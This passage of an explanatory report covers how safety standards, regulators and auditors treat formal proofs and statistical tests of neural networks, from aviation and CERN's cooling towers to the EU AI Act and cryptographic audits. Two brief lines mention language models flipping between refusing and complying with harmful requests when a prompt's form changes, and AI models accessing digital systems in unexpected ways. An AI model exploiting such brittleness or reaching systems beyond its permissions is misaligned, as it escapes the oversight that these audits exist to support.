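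The method quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs or values per input grows. With 1,000 values per input, the same test would take about 32 years. The Airbus stress networks have 216 inputs, and even two values for each would give about 10⁶⁵ combinations. Coarser rounding also makes the answers less accurate, so Cofer recommends the method only for some simple systems. For other systems, the developer needs a verifier that can check a whole range of input values at once.

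Cofer's proposal dates from 2023. Neither EASA's initial policy nor the first issue of ED-324 would allow a network of any size at level A. An applicant could still try the FAA's issue-paper process, but would have to help develop the means of compliance and would have no published level A example to follow.

### An argument for level A

The FAA has paid for research into what such an argument might look like. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of the runway after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings photograph the runway. Neural networks estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line, and the flight management system and autopilot use these estimates to steer. In one version a pilot can take over,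 and in the other no human is involved. The researchers, from GE Aerospace and related companies, assumed level A to test their method on a severe case.

The method uses the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing standards don't fit. In place of a long list of objectives, the applicant has to show three things:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is a correct and complete statement of what people want the system to do.
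- Correctness: the system does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the system that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

For each property, Paul and colleagues build an argument from premises, and the applicant must supply evidence for every premise. They assess possible failures separately for the whole system, the subsystem that perceives the runway, and the network inside it. This connects errors in the network's output to their possible effects on the aircraft, which a proof about the network alone would leave out. Their requirements also cover the flight management system that receives the estimates.

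A neural network verifier could supply evidence for correctness, and perhaps for innocuity, by showing that no input in a region produces a dangerous output, but it could not establish intent. For example, one ACAS Xu property covered an intruder "directly ahead" only within 1,800 feet. If the engineers had meant it to cover every intruder directly ahead, the property would fail to meet the intent requirement even though the proof was valid.

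The study is a long way from an approval. It doesn't represent FAA policy, and Paul and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs further work before it is robust and practical. They chose the runway system from four candidates by a score that gave a weight of 9 each to the complexity of the AI and the chance to publish, and 0 to the maturity of the existing verification evidence. That makes sense for a study of how to structure an argument, but an applicant would also have to find the evidence. For the runway cameras, the central claim would be that the distance estimate is accurate for every image of a runway, in any light or weather. Stating that claim for a verifier poses the same problem as the pedestrian detector did.

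## Safety standards for cars, railways, industrial plant and medical devices

Outside aviation, many safety standards for computer-controlled equipment are industry-specific adaptations of a general standard, IEC 61508. These standards have recommended mathematical proof for critical software for years, but they were not written for trained neural networks. Most of the newer documents that cover such networks are guidance or drafts.

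### Industrial plant

IEC 61508 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a protective system working when needed. ISA SafeSec (2024), a set of slides for industrial safety engineers, uses the example of a pressure vessel. Sensors measure the pressure, and a programmable controller closes a shutdown valve if the pressure gets too high. The process industry calls this a safety instrumented system and follows its own version of the standard, IEC 61511.

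Each safety function gets a safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a function that acts only on demand, such as the shutdown valve, SIL 1 allows up to one failure in 10 demands and SIL 4 up to one in 10,000. Software faults are systematic, meaning that a program fails in the same way whenever the same conditions arise. IEC 61508 therefore grades development techniques by SIL instead of relying on a measured failure rate.

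The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Its software part classes AI as "not recommended" at every level above SIL 1, according to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. A developer may still use AI at those levels by justifying it and getting the assessor to agree, but the standard gives little help with the justification. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, the German commission that represents workplace safety in standards work, reported that the standard held "no usable information" on the subject.

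*Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) notes that both IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 recommend formal methods for conventional programs. Few plants follow the recommendation, which *Working Together for Safer Systems* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues) attributes to the complexity of the methods and the need for experts. An industrial assessor who is given a proof about a neural network may well never have seen a proof about any program before.

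### Three classes of AI

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, was the first attempt to fill the gap. It observes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that in some of them its use is "explicitly forbidden". As a technical report, it offers information and sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

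- Class I: existing safety standards are enough to develop and assess it.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that make up the difference.
- Class III: nobody can yet identify a sufficient set of methods.

The next edition of IEC 61508 will probably use these classes. The draft of its first part, BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, covers class I software, and class II software "in combination with the additional requirements provided in ISO/IEC TS 22440". That technical specification is meant to turn the ideas in TR 5469 into requirements. Class III appears only in a note about the hardware that runs it.

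A proof could therefore affect whether a standard covers a network. If a developer can state and prove the important properties of a small controller, there is a good argument for putting it in class II. The pedestrian detector looks more like class III, because nobody can write down the property to prove.

Neither document was ready in spring 2026. The specification's third part, a collection of examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed comments on it on 11 April. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the new edition of IEC 61508 as expected in early 2027. The 2010 edition applies until then.

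### A cooling tower at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has tried to verify a neural network for controlling industrial cooling towers. The Large Hadron Collider needs chilled water, and the towers remove the heat by spraying hot water down through rising air. A tower can run its fan (ventilation), spray with the fan off (showering), or skip the spraying (bypass). The controller must choose the mode and fan speed that keep the water within strict temperature limits using the least energy.

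An optimisation program can calculate the best choice, but it needs too much memory and computing power for a programmable logic controller (PLC), the rugged computer that runs most industrial equipment. CERN's engineers therefore trained a neural network to imitate the program. The network takes three temperatures as input and has four hidden layers of eight neurons each. *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2023) checked a preliminary version that CERN did not intend to deploy.

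The three tools used were PLCverif, which was developed at CERN and analyses the PLC program itself; Z3, a general logic solver; and nnenum, one of the verifiers from the yearly contest. The times below are in seconds, and the first two rows give averages over several queries.

| Property | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some input leads to each mode | 4,932 | 454 | under 1 | Inputs found, as hoped |
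| Some input leads to a given range of fan speeds | 6,162 | 1,741 | under 1 | Inputs found |
| In ventilation mode, the fan runs at 60–100% | 2,469 | 1,049 | could not check | Violated |
| Higher temperatures never end ventilation mode | 144 | 727 | under 1 | Violated |
| The calculation of the mode scores never overflows | 11 | could not check | could not check | Held |
| Small input changes never change the mode | 3,517 | 2,820 | could not check | Violated |

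The violation of the fan-speed limit was a real fault. When Lopez-Miguel and colleagues entered the temperatures that caused it into a Siemens simulator running the original PLC code, the network broke the limit again. The violation in the last row is less worrying, because any controller with more than one mode has to switch between them somewhere. The researchers planned to use those counterexamples to locate the borders between modes.

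nnenum was by far the fastest tool, but it needed the most preparation. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had to convert the weights from PLC code to ONNX by hand, remove the final layer that turns scores into probabilities, and split the network in two. After the split, nnenum could no longer check a property that involved both the mode and the fan speed. They also tried α,β-CROWN, which has won the contest repeatedly, but gave up because of problems with compatibility and reproducibility. For an engineer with a network this small, ease of use would probably matter more than the contest rankings.

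Testing every possible input worked better than any of the tools. The team had limited each temperature to one decimal place within a fixed range, which left 51 × 41 × 131 = 273,921 possible inputs. A Python program tested all of them in 288 seconds and checked every property at once. As with Cofer's dense tests for aircraft, this amounts to a proof if the real controller also rounds its inputs to one decimal place. If it doesn't, neither the tests nor PLCverif's result covers the readings in between.

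The published assertions also show how easily errors can arise when a property is translated. Ventilation is mode 0 in the fan-speed property but mode 2 in the one about higher temperatures, and the fan speed is a percentage in one property and a fraction in another. These may only be misprints, but an assessor would still have to ask about them, because a tool will check an assertion even if it misstates the intended property.

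### What IEC 61511 leaves out

CERN could not have used IEC 61511 to approve the cooling-tower network as a safety system, even if the network had satisfied all six properties. Fink, Adiego and colleagues report in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that the standard "does not consider the use of neural networks for safety instrumented systems". However, the network was only meant to control the plant efficiently. A plant can use such a network for control and leave protection to a separate conventional system.

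TR 5469 covers this arrangement as well. It includes non-AI safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits. For the cooling tower, one line of ordinary code would prevent every violation of the fan-speed limit. In ventilation mode, it would replace the network's speed v with

min(100, max(60, v))

If the network returned 45%, the fan would run at 60%. An assessor, for example from one of Germany's TÜV companies, could judge the line of code that overrides the network under the existing standard, without assessing the network itself. The approval would then rest on the conventional code, and a product described as "an approved safety system with AI" could contain an unapproved network. A buyer should therefore ask which part of the product the assessor examined.

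A limit on the network's output can't guarantee some safety requirements, such as Fink and colleagues' example of a temperature that must never go above 60°C. The temperature depends on the network, the plant and everything the controller has done before, so a proof about one output is not enough. Many tools calculate which states the plant can reach in a fixed number of steps. If the controller acts every ten seconds, a proof over 20 steps covers 200 seconds. To cover unlimited time, the team needs an argument that a safe state always leads to another safe state, like the one for vancomycin doses. Fink and colleagues describe a general form of this argument, called a barrier function, but finding one for a large network is still a research problem.

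They also recommend that a safety engineer write the requirement after a risk analysis, a control engineer turn it into limits on the plant, and a formal-methods expert translate those limits for the tool. The three usually have to repeat the process several times, partly because they use different technical languages. CERN would like a tool that the two engineers could use without the expert.

### Cars

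ISO 26262 is the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508. It grades safety functions from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most critical. It recommends but does not require formal verification for ordinary software at the two highest levels.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a braking computer that crashes. But a neural network can be dangerous without malfunctioning. It may overlook a pedestrian in fog even though the computer carried out every multiplication correctly. ISO 21448 covers these insufficiencies in the intended function.

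ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts both standards to AI. It allows trained networks in safety-related functions, and even as the safety mechanism that guards another function. It also covers data, retraining, and how far developers can trust their training software. ISO concluded that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk, because the uses of AI in cars vary widely and the technology changes quickly. Each project therefore has to build its own assurance argument, a structured case, supported by evidence, for why the network is safe enough.

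According to Fink and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 recommends formal methods for high-risk systems. This gives developers some support for including a proof in their safety argument, but the proof has to relate to a hazard, such as the car braking too late. For that hazard, a proof that small changes to a photograph never make a detected pedestrian disappear would support the argument in conditions close to that photograph. The developer would still need evidence about pedestrians the network never detected.

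UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, also relies on such an argument, which it calls a safety case. It lists topics the case must address but largely lets the developer choose the evidence. According to its preface, conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle. Neither document therefore specifies a test or proof that is sufficient by itself.

### Railways

Railway engineers have more experience with formal proof than most engineers. Developers proved safety-critical parts of the software that drives trains on line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998. They used the B method, which derives a program from its specification in small, proved steps. EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, highly recommended formal proof at safety integrity levels 3 and 4. EN 50716 replaced it in 2023 and still grades techniques by integrity level.

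This experience does not transfer easily to neural networks. The B method starts from a complete specification and ends with code that provably meets it. A network usually has no such specification, and, as in aviation, nobody can trace its weights to requirements. The developer can still prove a narrower claim, such as that a speed estimate never changes by more than 1 km/h when the sensor reading changes slightly. A railway assessor would probably understand such a proof better than most, but would also notice that it covers much less than a B proof.

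EN 50128 listed AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" from SIL 1 upwards. That entry concerned software that reacts to faults during operation, so it probably did not apply to every trained network. Developers who want to use a network for a critical railway function still have to persuade the assessor case by case, which is easier if a conventional system can stop the train.

### Medical devices

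The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, many of which help doctors read scans. It has far more experience with trained networks than any other regulator in this section, and it gained that experience without requiring formal proofs.

Most of these devices reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo process, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval. In each case, FDA reviewers assess whether the device is safe and effective for its intended patients.

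The FDA mainly asks makers of AI medical devices for statistical evidence. In draft guidance from January 2025, it asked them to describe their training and test data, keep the two separate, and report performance with confidence intervals, including results for relevant groups of patients, clinical sites and types of equipment. Such results help show whether a device is robust in the everyday sense of still working in another hospital. A local robustness proof is much narrower, since a different scanner can change an image far more than a verifier's ε allows. For the vancomycin controller, the FDA would want evidence from real patients as well as the proof about overdoses.

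Makers also need to update their networks, and a significant change normally requires a new submission. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should describe the changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a maker could plan to retrain an X-ray network on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it still detects at least 95% of fractures in a fixed test set.

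Formal verification would fit quite well into such a protocol. A proof no longer applies once the maker retrains the network, so the protocol could require the maker to run the same verifier on the same properties before each release and to withhold any version that fails. This might take minutes for a small network. The FDA would still have to agree that the properties matter to patients.

### A standard for proving robustness

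An assessor in any of these industries can turn to ISO/IEC 24029, a series on the robustness of neural networks. Its second part, from ISO/IEC (2023), is about formal methods. The assessment has three main steps:

1. Build a mathematical model that captures everything the network can do.
2. State the requirement mathematically.
3. Apply a formal method, which gives a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

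Before this, the developer has to define the domain, the set of inputs that the network is supposed to handle. For a face detector, this might mean faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels with more than 70% of the face visible. The standard requires such attributes to be clearly defined, but they describe faces rather than pixel values, so someone still has to translate them into a P that a verifier can use.

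The standard covers four kinds of property: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. Stability is roughly local robustness, as it was for Cofer. A developer can check whether the output stays within a given threshold, or find how large a region is stable. Sensitivity concerns changes that should affect the output, such as a tumour appearing on a scan. (A note in the published text describes a more sensitive network as "less likely" to respond to informative changes, which is probably a mistake, since the 2022 draft had it the other way round.) Relevance ranks the inputs by their influence on the output, and reachability concerns the states a system can enter.

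The standard provides a method for assessing robustness, but each sector's own rules determine how much robustness a product needs and what else it must do, so following the standard is not enough for approval. For example, a network that labels every image "car" is perfectly stable, and a verifier could prove this quickly, but it would be useless to a carmaker because it cannot tell objects apart.

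A third part, on statistical methods, was still a draft in December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It would require developers to set robustness thresholds, justify them in their documentation, and test disturbances both separately and in meaningful combinations, such as rain and darkness. It also recommends rechecking the thresholds when a different number format or chip changes the network's arithmetic, which would help with the rounding problems that most verifiers do not account for.

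Suppose a team proves that its network is stable around 900 of 1,000 test images. Under this series, the team can report the result, the domain, the method and the 100 failures in terms that another assessor will understand. Whether 900 is enough depends on what happens in the other 100 cases. The result might be excellent for a machine that sorts parcels. But if the machine stops a press when it sees a hand, an assessor would want to know what the network does in each of those 100 cases, and what stops the press if the network is wrong.

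## What AI law and auditors do with a proof

A bank that uses a model to score loan applicants has no equivalent of DO-178C or IEC 61508 to follow. In Europe, its duties for the model come largely from the AI Act, which sets the same basic requirements for high-risk systems in lending, recruitment, border control and many other fields. The Act does not require a mathematical proof, but the bank may offer one as evidence. No official rule specifies how much weight an assessor should give it.

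### Who assesses a high-risk system

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it for as long as people use the system. Robustness here means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, which is much broader than the local robustness that verifiers prove. The provider must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act sets no figure for accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, and Levy and Perl point out that it doesn't specify the form of the evidence either.

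Before launch, somebody has to check the system against the requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. The bank does this itself, as do the providers of most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Two other groups face more outside scrutiny, according to the European Commission's text of Article 43, which doesn't yet include the amendments of July 2026:

- The provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own substitute for them, called common specifications. Otherwise it must go to a notified body.
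- The maker of a product that already has its own EU safety law, such as a medical device or a lift, follows the procedure in that law. If the procedure involves a notified body, that body checks the AI requirements too.

The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took machinery out of the second group. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The maker of a press that stops when a camera detects a hand will therefore find its AI duties in the machinery rules.

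The same law postponed the high-risk requirements, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for products. The Legal 500 notes that these dates don't depend on when the standards appear, and warns companies not to count on another extension.

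A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the requirements until its maker significantly changes the design, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank could therefore launch an unverified model in November 2027 and not need a conformity assessment for years, as long as it didn't significantly change the design. It isn't clear whether retraining the model on new data would count as a significant change.

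A system that has passed an assessment needs a new assessment if it is substantially modified. If the system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A provider could include a verifier in such a plan, as a device maker could in the FDA's change control plans.

### One standard in the Official Journal

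Harmonised standards are meant to save providers from having to argue from scratch that they meet each legal requirement. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write a standard. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law and, if so, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Once it is cited, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. An authority that disagrees must show that the particular system falls short.

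The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, records two missed deadlines in 2025 and only one harmonised standard so far. That standard, EN 18286, sets requirements for a provider's quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert dates its citation to 14 October.

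Publishing a standard does not by itself have that legal effect. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published standards from the responsible committee and 35 in development. The standards that matter most for a proof are still unfinished, according to the project pages for the *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards body.

| Document | Subject | State in autumn 2026 | Presumption of conformity |
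|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited on 14 October 2026 | Yes, for quality management |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development | No |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Draft, dated January 2027 | No |
| EN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Work began on 4 August 2026 | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods for robustness | Published in 2023 as an international standard | No |

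The timetable is tight. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to citation. If the robustness standard takes as long, CEN and CENELEC must adopt it by early September 2027 for banks to have it when their duties begin. The separate part on accuracy, which DIN has listed as a project only since August 2026, seems even less likely to be ready.

### A proof without a presumption

Suppose the bank has proved that changing the gender field never changes its model's decision. It can include the proof in its technical documentation, along with the exact property proved, a checksum of the weights and the version of the verifier. An authority inspecting the bank can treat this as evidence but doesn't have to presume that the bank complies with the Act. The bank still has to explain why the property helps to meet one of the Act's requirements.

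A proof currently has the same status as ordinary test results. That may change once the Commission cites a robustness standard. A bank that follows the standard will then get the presumption of conformity, but relying on a proof instead won't be enough unless the standard provides for that kind of proof. Following the ISO/IEC (2023) standard on formal methods doesn't give a bank the presumption, because the Commission hasn't cited it.

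A provider of face recognition that applies only part of a harmonised standard and fills the gap with a proof also loses the right to assess its own system, however good the proof is.

The bank's proof also covers less than a customer might think. The property it proves holds trivially for any model that never receives gender as an input, but such a model could still penalise part-time work, which is more common among women. A lawyer looking for indirect discrimination would want the approval rates for men and women, which depend on who applies as well as on the model's weights.

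A proof may benefit suppliers more than banks. According to The Legal 500, the amended Article 25 specifies the information, technical access and assistance that the original provider of a system must give a firm that turns it into a high-risk system. It also requires written agreements with suppliers of models and tools. A supplier could agree to deliver a zero-knowledge proof of a stated property with each version of its model. The bank could then check the property without receiving the weights, although the supplier might still have to provide other kinds of access.

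### Judging the process or the product

EN 18286 concerns how a provider runs its organisation, which does not by itself determine whether its models are good. A bank could follow the standard faithfully and still train a bad model. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, notified bodies therefore examine the quality management system and, separately, the technical documentation of the AI system. They can ask for further tests or run their own. If other reasonable means aren't enough, they can demand access to the trained model and its parameters.

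A proof belongs with the technical documentation. It can establish facts about a model's specific weights that a review of the provider's procedures could not. But it doesn't show that the provider collected its data properly or will take the same care over the next version.

People who work on AI assessment in Germany expect the process to matter more. *AI Certification*, by Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, summarises two of their studies. For the first, they worked with companies in car making, finance and food manufacturing, and interviewed certification experts, developers and other employees. They used the results to design a framework for documenting an AI application through four stages of development.

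Many of the practitioners relied on the AI Assessment Catalogue, a German guideline of about 160 pages. They found it too long and weren't sure that following it would satisfy the AI Act. It was mainly meant for final assessments, so it gave developers little help during development. The practitioners wanted named tools, usable instructions and clearly defined performance thresholds. They had high hopes for the coming standards but some doubt about how practical these would be, and a quality management standard is unlikely to provide the thresholds they wanted.

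The second study consisted of 15 interviews with experts in certification and explainable AI, a set of methods for showing why a model gave a particular output. The experts had used explanations to spot biases and to discuss models with colleagues, but didn't think explanations could establish whether a model is safe to use. They saw more promise in formal verification that gives guarantees, including statistical ones, and in models whose reasoning is transparent by design.

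Fifteen specialists are too few to show how common this opinion is, and their hope for a method doesn't mean they have used it in an assessment. Fresz and colleagues conclude that formal verification can help make AI systems safe but doesn't solve the problem of certification as a whole.

### A failure rate set by the regulator

Levy and Perl propose a way to obtain the missing thresholds. Their starting point is that test scores can be fragile. In one experiment they cite, small changes in a prompt's form made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. A model could therefore pass a safety test in one format and fail it in another.

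Their procedure has two stages. First, an authority publicly fixes the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of disturbances that the system must tolerate, ε. (The definition of local robustness used δ for a change in the output instead.) Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, which also implies that society accepts a certain number of accidents. They insist that choosing δ is a value judgement that developers shouldn't make for themselves.

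In the second stage, the developer measures the system against these figures with a method called gRoMA:

1. Draw inputs at random from one category, for example photographs of pedestrians, and keep those that the network classifies correctly.
2. For each input, estimate the chance that a random disturbance within ε changes the answer. This uses RoMA, the noise test that Levy and Perl recommend for large networks.
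3. Average these chances.
4. Add a margin for the luck of the draw. The system passes if the total is no higher than δ.

The measurement gives a bound that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99%. An authority can repeat the measurement without seeing the model's weights, so the bound is easier to test than most other documents in a compliance file. A failed repeat would defeat the developer's claim.

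Levy and Perl prefer statistical testing to formal verification partly because they wrongly infer a size limit for verifiers, and partly because a verifier needs the model's weights. The need for weights is a problem for an authority that can only query a hosted model, but less so for the developer, who has the weights and could publish a zero-knowledge proof of the result. Probably a stronger argument for statistical testing is that it needs only labelled photographs of pedestrians, whereas a verifier needs a formula defining a pedestrian, which nobody can write.

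The margin in the fourth step comes from Hoeffding's inequality. To keep the margin down to t with 99% confidence, the developer needs

n = ln(100) / (2t²)

inputs. For a margin of one percentage point, that is about 23,000 photographs, which is feasible. But Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an emergency braking system and a δ of 10⁻⁹. A margin that small takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs, or some 73,000 years at a million per second. Even a more economical formula, for a test in which nothing at all goes wrong, requires 4.6 billion independent trials. The braking example describes the procedure and gives no measurements.

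Aviation's figure of 10⁻⁹ is a rate per hour, while gRoMA estimates a probability per disturbed image, so the two can't be compared directly. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 in an hour. The first step of the procedure also discards every photograph that the network gets wrong, so a detector that misses one pedestrian in ten under perfect conditions could still get an excellent score. An authority would have to set a separate limit for ordinary errors.

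A statistical bound also holds only for the distribution from which the developer drew the samples. Suppose that a detector fails on 0.1% of images in daylight and 2% at dusk. If 5% of the sampled images show dusk, the average failure rate is 0.195%, which meets a limit of 0.5%. In a northern December, half of the driving might take place at dusk, and the same network would then fail on 1.05% of images, about twice the limit. A proof covers every input in its region no matter how often each one occurs, so it still applies when the season changes, unless the new inputs fall outside the region.

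Levy and Perl accept that a shift in conditions invalidates the result and that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. RoMA also assumes that scores are normally distributed, which is often false for language models given text with random typing errors. In one such test, RoMA's robustness estimate of 94.44% was close to the exact figure of 94.61%, but Levy and Perl agree that there is no formal guarantee without the normal distribution.

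For now, a team with a pedestrian detector can realistically aim for a statistical bound of around one in a hundred or one in a thousand. A team with a five-input controller can usually do better with a verifier.

### An audit by cryptographic proof

Both kinds of evidence are useless to a customer if the provider runs a different model. A cryptographic audit is designed to link the test to the deployed model while keeping the weights secret. For the bank, the audit would have four steps, each of which leaves something unverified that has to be trusted.

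1. The bank publishes a commitment to its model. This fixes the weights, but a loan decision also depends on the surrounding software, such as the rule that 30 points are enough for approval. The auditor has to trust that the commitment includes everything that can affect a decision, or inspect the software to find out.
2. The auditor fixes the scoring rule and then picks 1,000 past loans whose outcomes are known. As in zkLLMPoT, this has to happen after the commitment. The public has to trust the auditor to choose fairly and to keep the cases from leaking. Even an honest choice has a gap, since only people who got a loan had the chance to repay it. The test therefore gives little information about applicants whom the bank turned away.
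3. The bank runs the committed model on the 1,000 cases and proves its score. It can't make up the result, provided that the cryptography and the checking program are sound. It could still try many models and publish only the best attempt. If 20 poor models each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The auditor should therefore keep a record of every commitment the bank submits, including those that fail.
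4. The auditor checks that the bank uses the committed model for real decisions. This takes proofs of inference, attestation or spot checks, compared against the commitment from the first step. With spot checks, the auditor has to trust the bank on every decision that it doesn't sample. Every method also takes the applicant's details as given.

The proved score is exact for the 1,000 cases, but those cases are only a sample of the bank's loans. If the model gets 950 of the 1,000 right, its accuracy on similar loans probably lies between about 93.6% and 96.4%. A larger test, rather than more cryptography, would narrow that range.

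### Prototypes and what they cost

Researchers have built the parts for the first three steps. A test of 1,000 texts would take about 36 hours with zkLLMPoT. At its published speed, FlashProve would take about two hours, including the commitment, for the same number of tokens on a much larger model.

Models for structured data such as loan applications are smaller, and FairZK can prove in minutes that such a model is fair as a whole. FairProof produces a separate proof for each customer, which would take nearly 20 hours for 1,000 customers if the proofs were run one after another.

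This work looks much more manageable than proving every answer, since the developer does it once for each version of the model. Two hours of GPU time would add little to the weeks a company spends preparing a conformity assessment. The spot checks in the fourth step continue for as long as the model is in use, but the auditor can choose how many to run.

Attestation is another way to run the test. The developer loads its encrypted weights into a shielded machine, and the auditor loads the encrypted questions. An agreed program runs the test, and its output includes the score and the checksum of the weights. The chip signs a statement that identifies the program. With the slowdowns measured on NVIDIA's B200 chips, a one-hour test would take a minute or two longer on a well-tuned machine and up to about 40 minutes longer on an untuned one.

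The attested version is cheaper than a zero-knowledge proof, and because the test runs in a shielded machine, the auditor can keep the questions secret and reuse them. A developer who proves its own score with a zero-knowledge proof has to see the questions, so the auditor needs new ones for the next version of the model. With the attested version, both sides have to trust the hardware and read the agreed program carefully, because a program that printed too much could reveal the questions or the weights.

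### Whether anyone accepts such an audit

No regulator seems to have published a rule that accepts a cryptographic or attested audit as sufficient evidence. Under the AI Act, a provider that assesses itself can include such an audit in its documentation, where it has the same standing as any other evidence. A notified body has less need for one, because it can demand the model's parameters after exhausting "other reasonable means". A zero-knowledge proof might count as one of those means, but this is untested.

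Providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have even less guidance. According to the European Parliament, the Commission hadn't requested any harmonised standards for these models as of October 2026. The Commission instead points providers to a code of practice, but following the code gives no presumption of conformity.

Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. The commitment is part of an accord with the Trump administration, not a licensing rule like those in aviation. An independent committee of each company's board should meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

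The auditors' task is still vague. The White House statement, as Reuters quotes it, gives them "model safety" to monitor but no test, pass mark or minimum access to the models. Its most specific technical aim, ensuring that models don't access digital systems in unexpected ways, falls under the companies' internal controls, which they also have to announce by the end of December. An auditor might well examine those controls, but the statement doesn't assign this task to anyone outside the companies.

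A neural network verifier could contribute little to such an audit, since nobody has defined "unexpected" access as a formal property and the models are far too large to verify. Evidence about which model ran would be easier to add. An auditor could record a checksum of the weights it tested, then ask the company to show, by attestation, that its servers load weights with the same checksum. This would reveal whether the company had changed the model without announcing it, and would not require a proof for every answer.

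## Deciding whether a proof is worth its price

Money spent on a proof could instead pay for more testing, a simpler model, or a few lines of ordinary code that override the network when it goes wrong. Managers can estimate the cost of a proof fairly well, but the return is harder to estimate because companies have published very few figures for it.

### A rough budget

Suppose a company wants to prove a property of a small controller, and a verification specialist costs it $200,000 a year. If she needs six months to write the property, connect it to the real system and get a verifier working, her time costs $100,000. The 167 machine-hours in the earlier budget add about $330 at $2 an hour. Her time is nearly the whole cost, so a faster verifier would hardly change the total.

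Suppose also that the fault would cost the company $10 million in recalls and claims. The proof pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that fault by more than one percentage point. If testing has already brought the chance down to half a percent, the proof can save at most $50,000.

Two other costs, delay and lost accuracy, can easily exceed the salary. If the product would earn $50,000 a month and has to wait for the proof, a six-month delay costs $300,000. Lost accuracy can cost more. Image classifiers trained to be provable against even small disturbances lost roughly ten percentage points of accuracy. With that loss, a firm that sorts a million parcels a month would missort another 100,000 each month. At 50 cents each, that is $600,000 a year. A controller with five inputs may lose almost no accuracy, so it makes sense to train a provable version and measure the loss before hiring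 anyone.

A company pays for a proof about behaviour once per version of the model, however many customers it has, but it pays for a new proof of inference with every answer. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times the GPU time of an ordinary run. Proofs of inference therefore make most sense for rare, high-stakes decisions.

### After each retraining

Retraining changes the weights, so the old proof does not cover the new ones. Retraining also raises new questions for the regulator, according to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. Conventional software has a milder form of the same problem. Apple proved a cryptographic library correct, but its engineers have to update it conservatively because the audits take so long, according to Inc. Russia.

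The most expensive part of the work can often be reused when a model is retrained. The written property still applies as long as the inputs keep their meaning. In the vancomycin project, Sirman and colleagues wrote their Rocq proof for any function that satisfies the condition on a single dose. A retrained controller needs only a new run of Marabou to check that condition, and the inductive proof stays the same.

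Some of the verifier's results can also remain valid after retraining. The output y of the two-neuron network in the section on verifiers had a true minimum of 0, while the property only required y to stay above −0.25. Suppose retraining moves each of the four first-layer weights by at most 0.02. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the sum entering each neuron moves by at most 0.04. ReLU can't enlarge a change, so y moves by at most 0.08 and the property still holds. If the weights move by up to 0.1, the same reasoning allows y to fall as low as −0.4, so the team has to run the verifier again.

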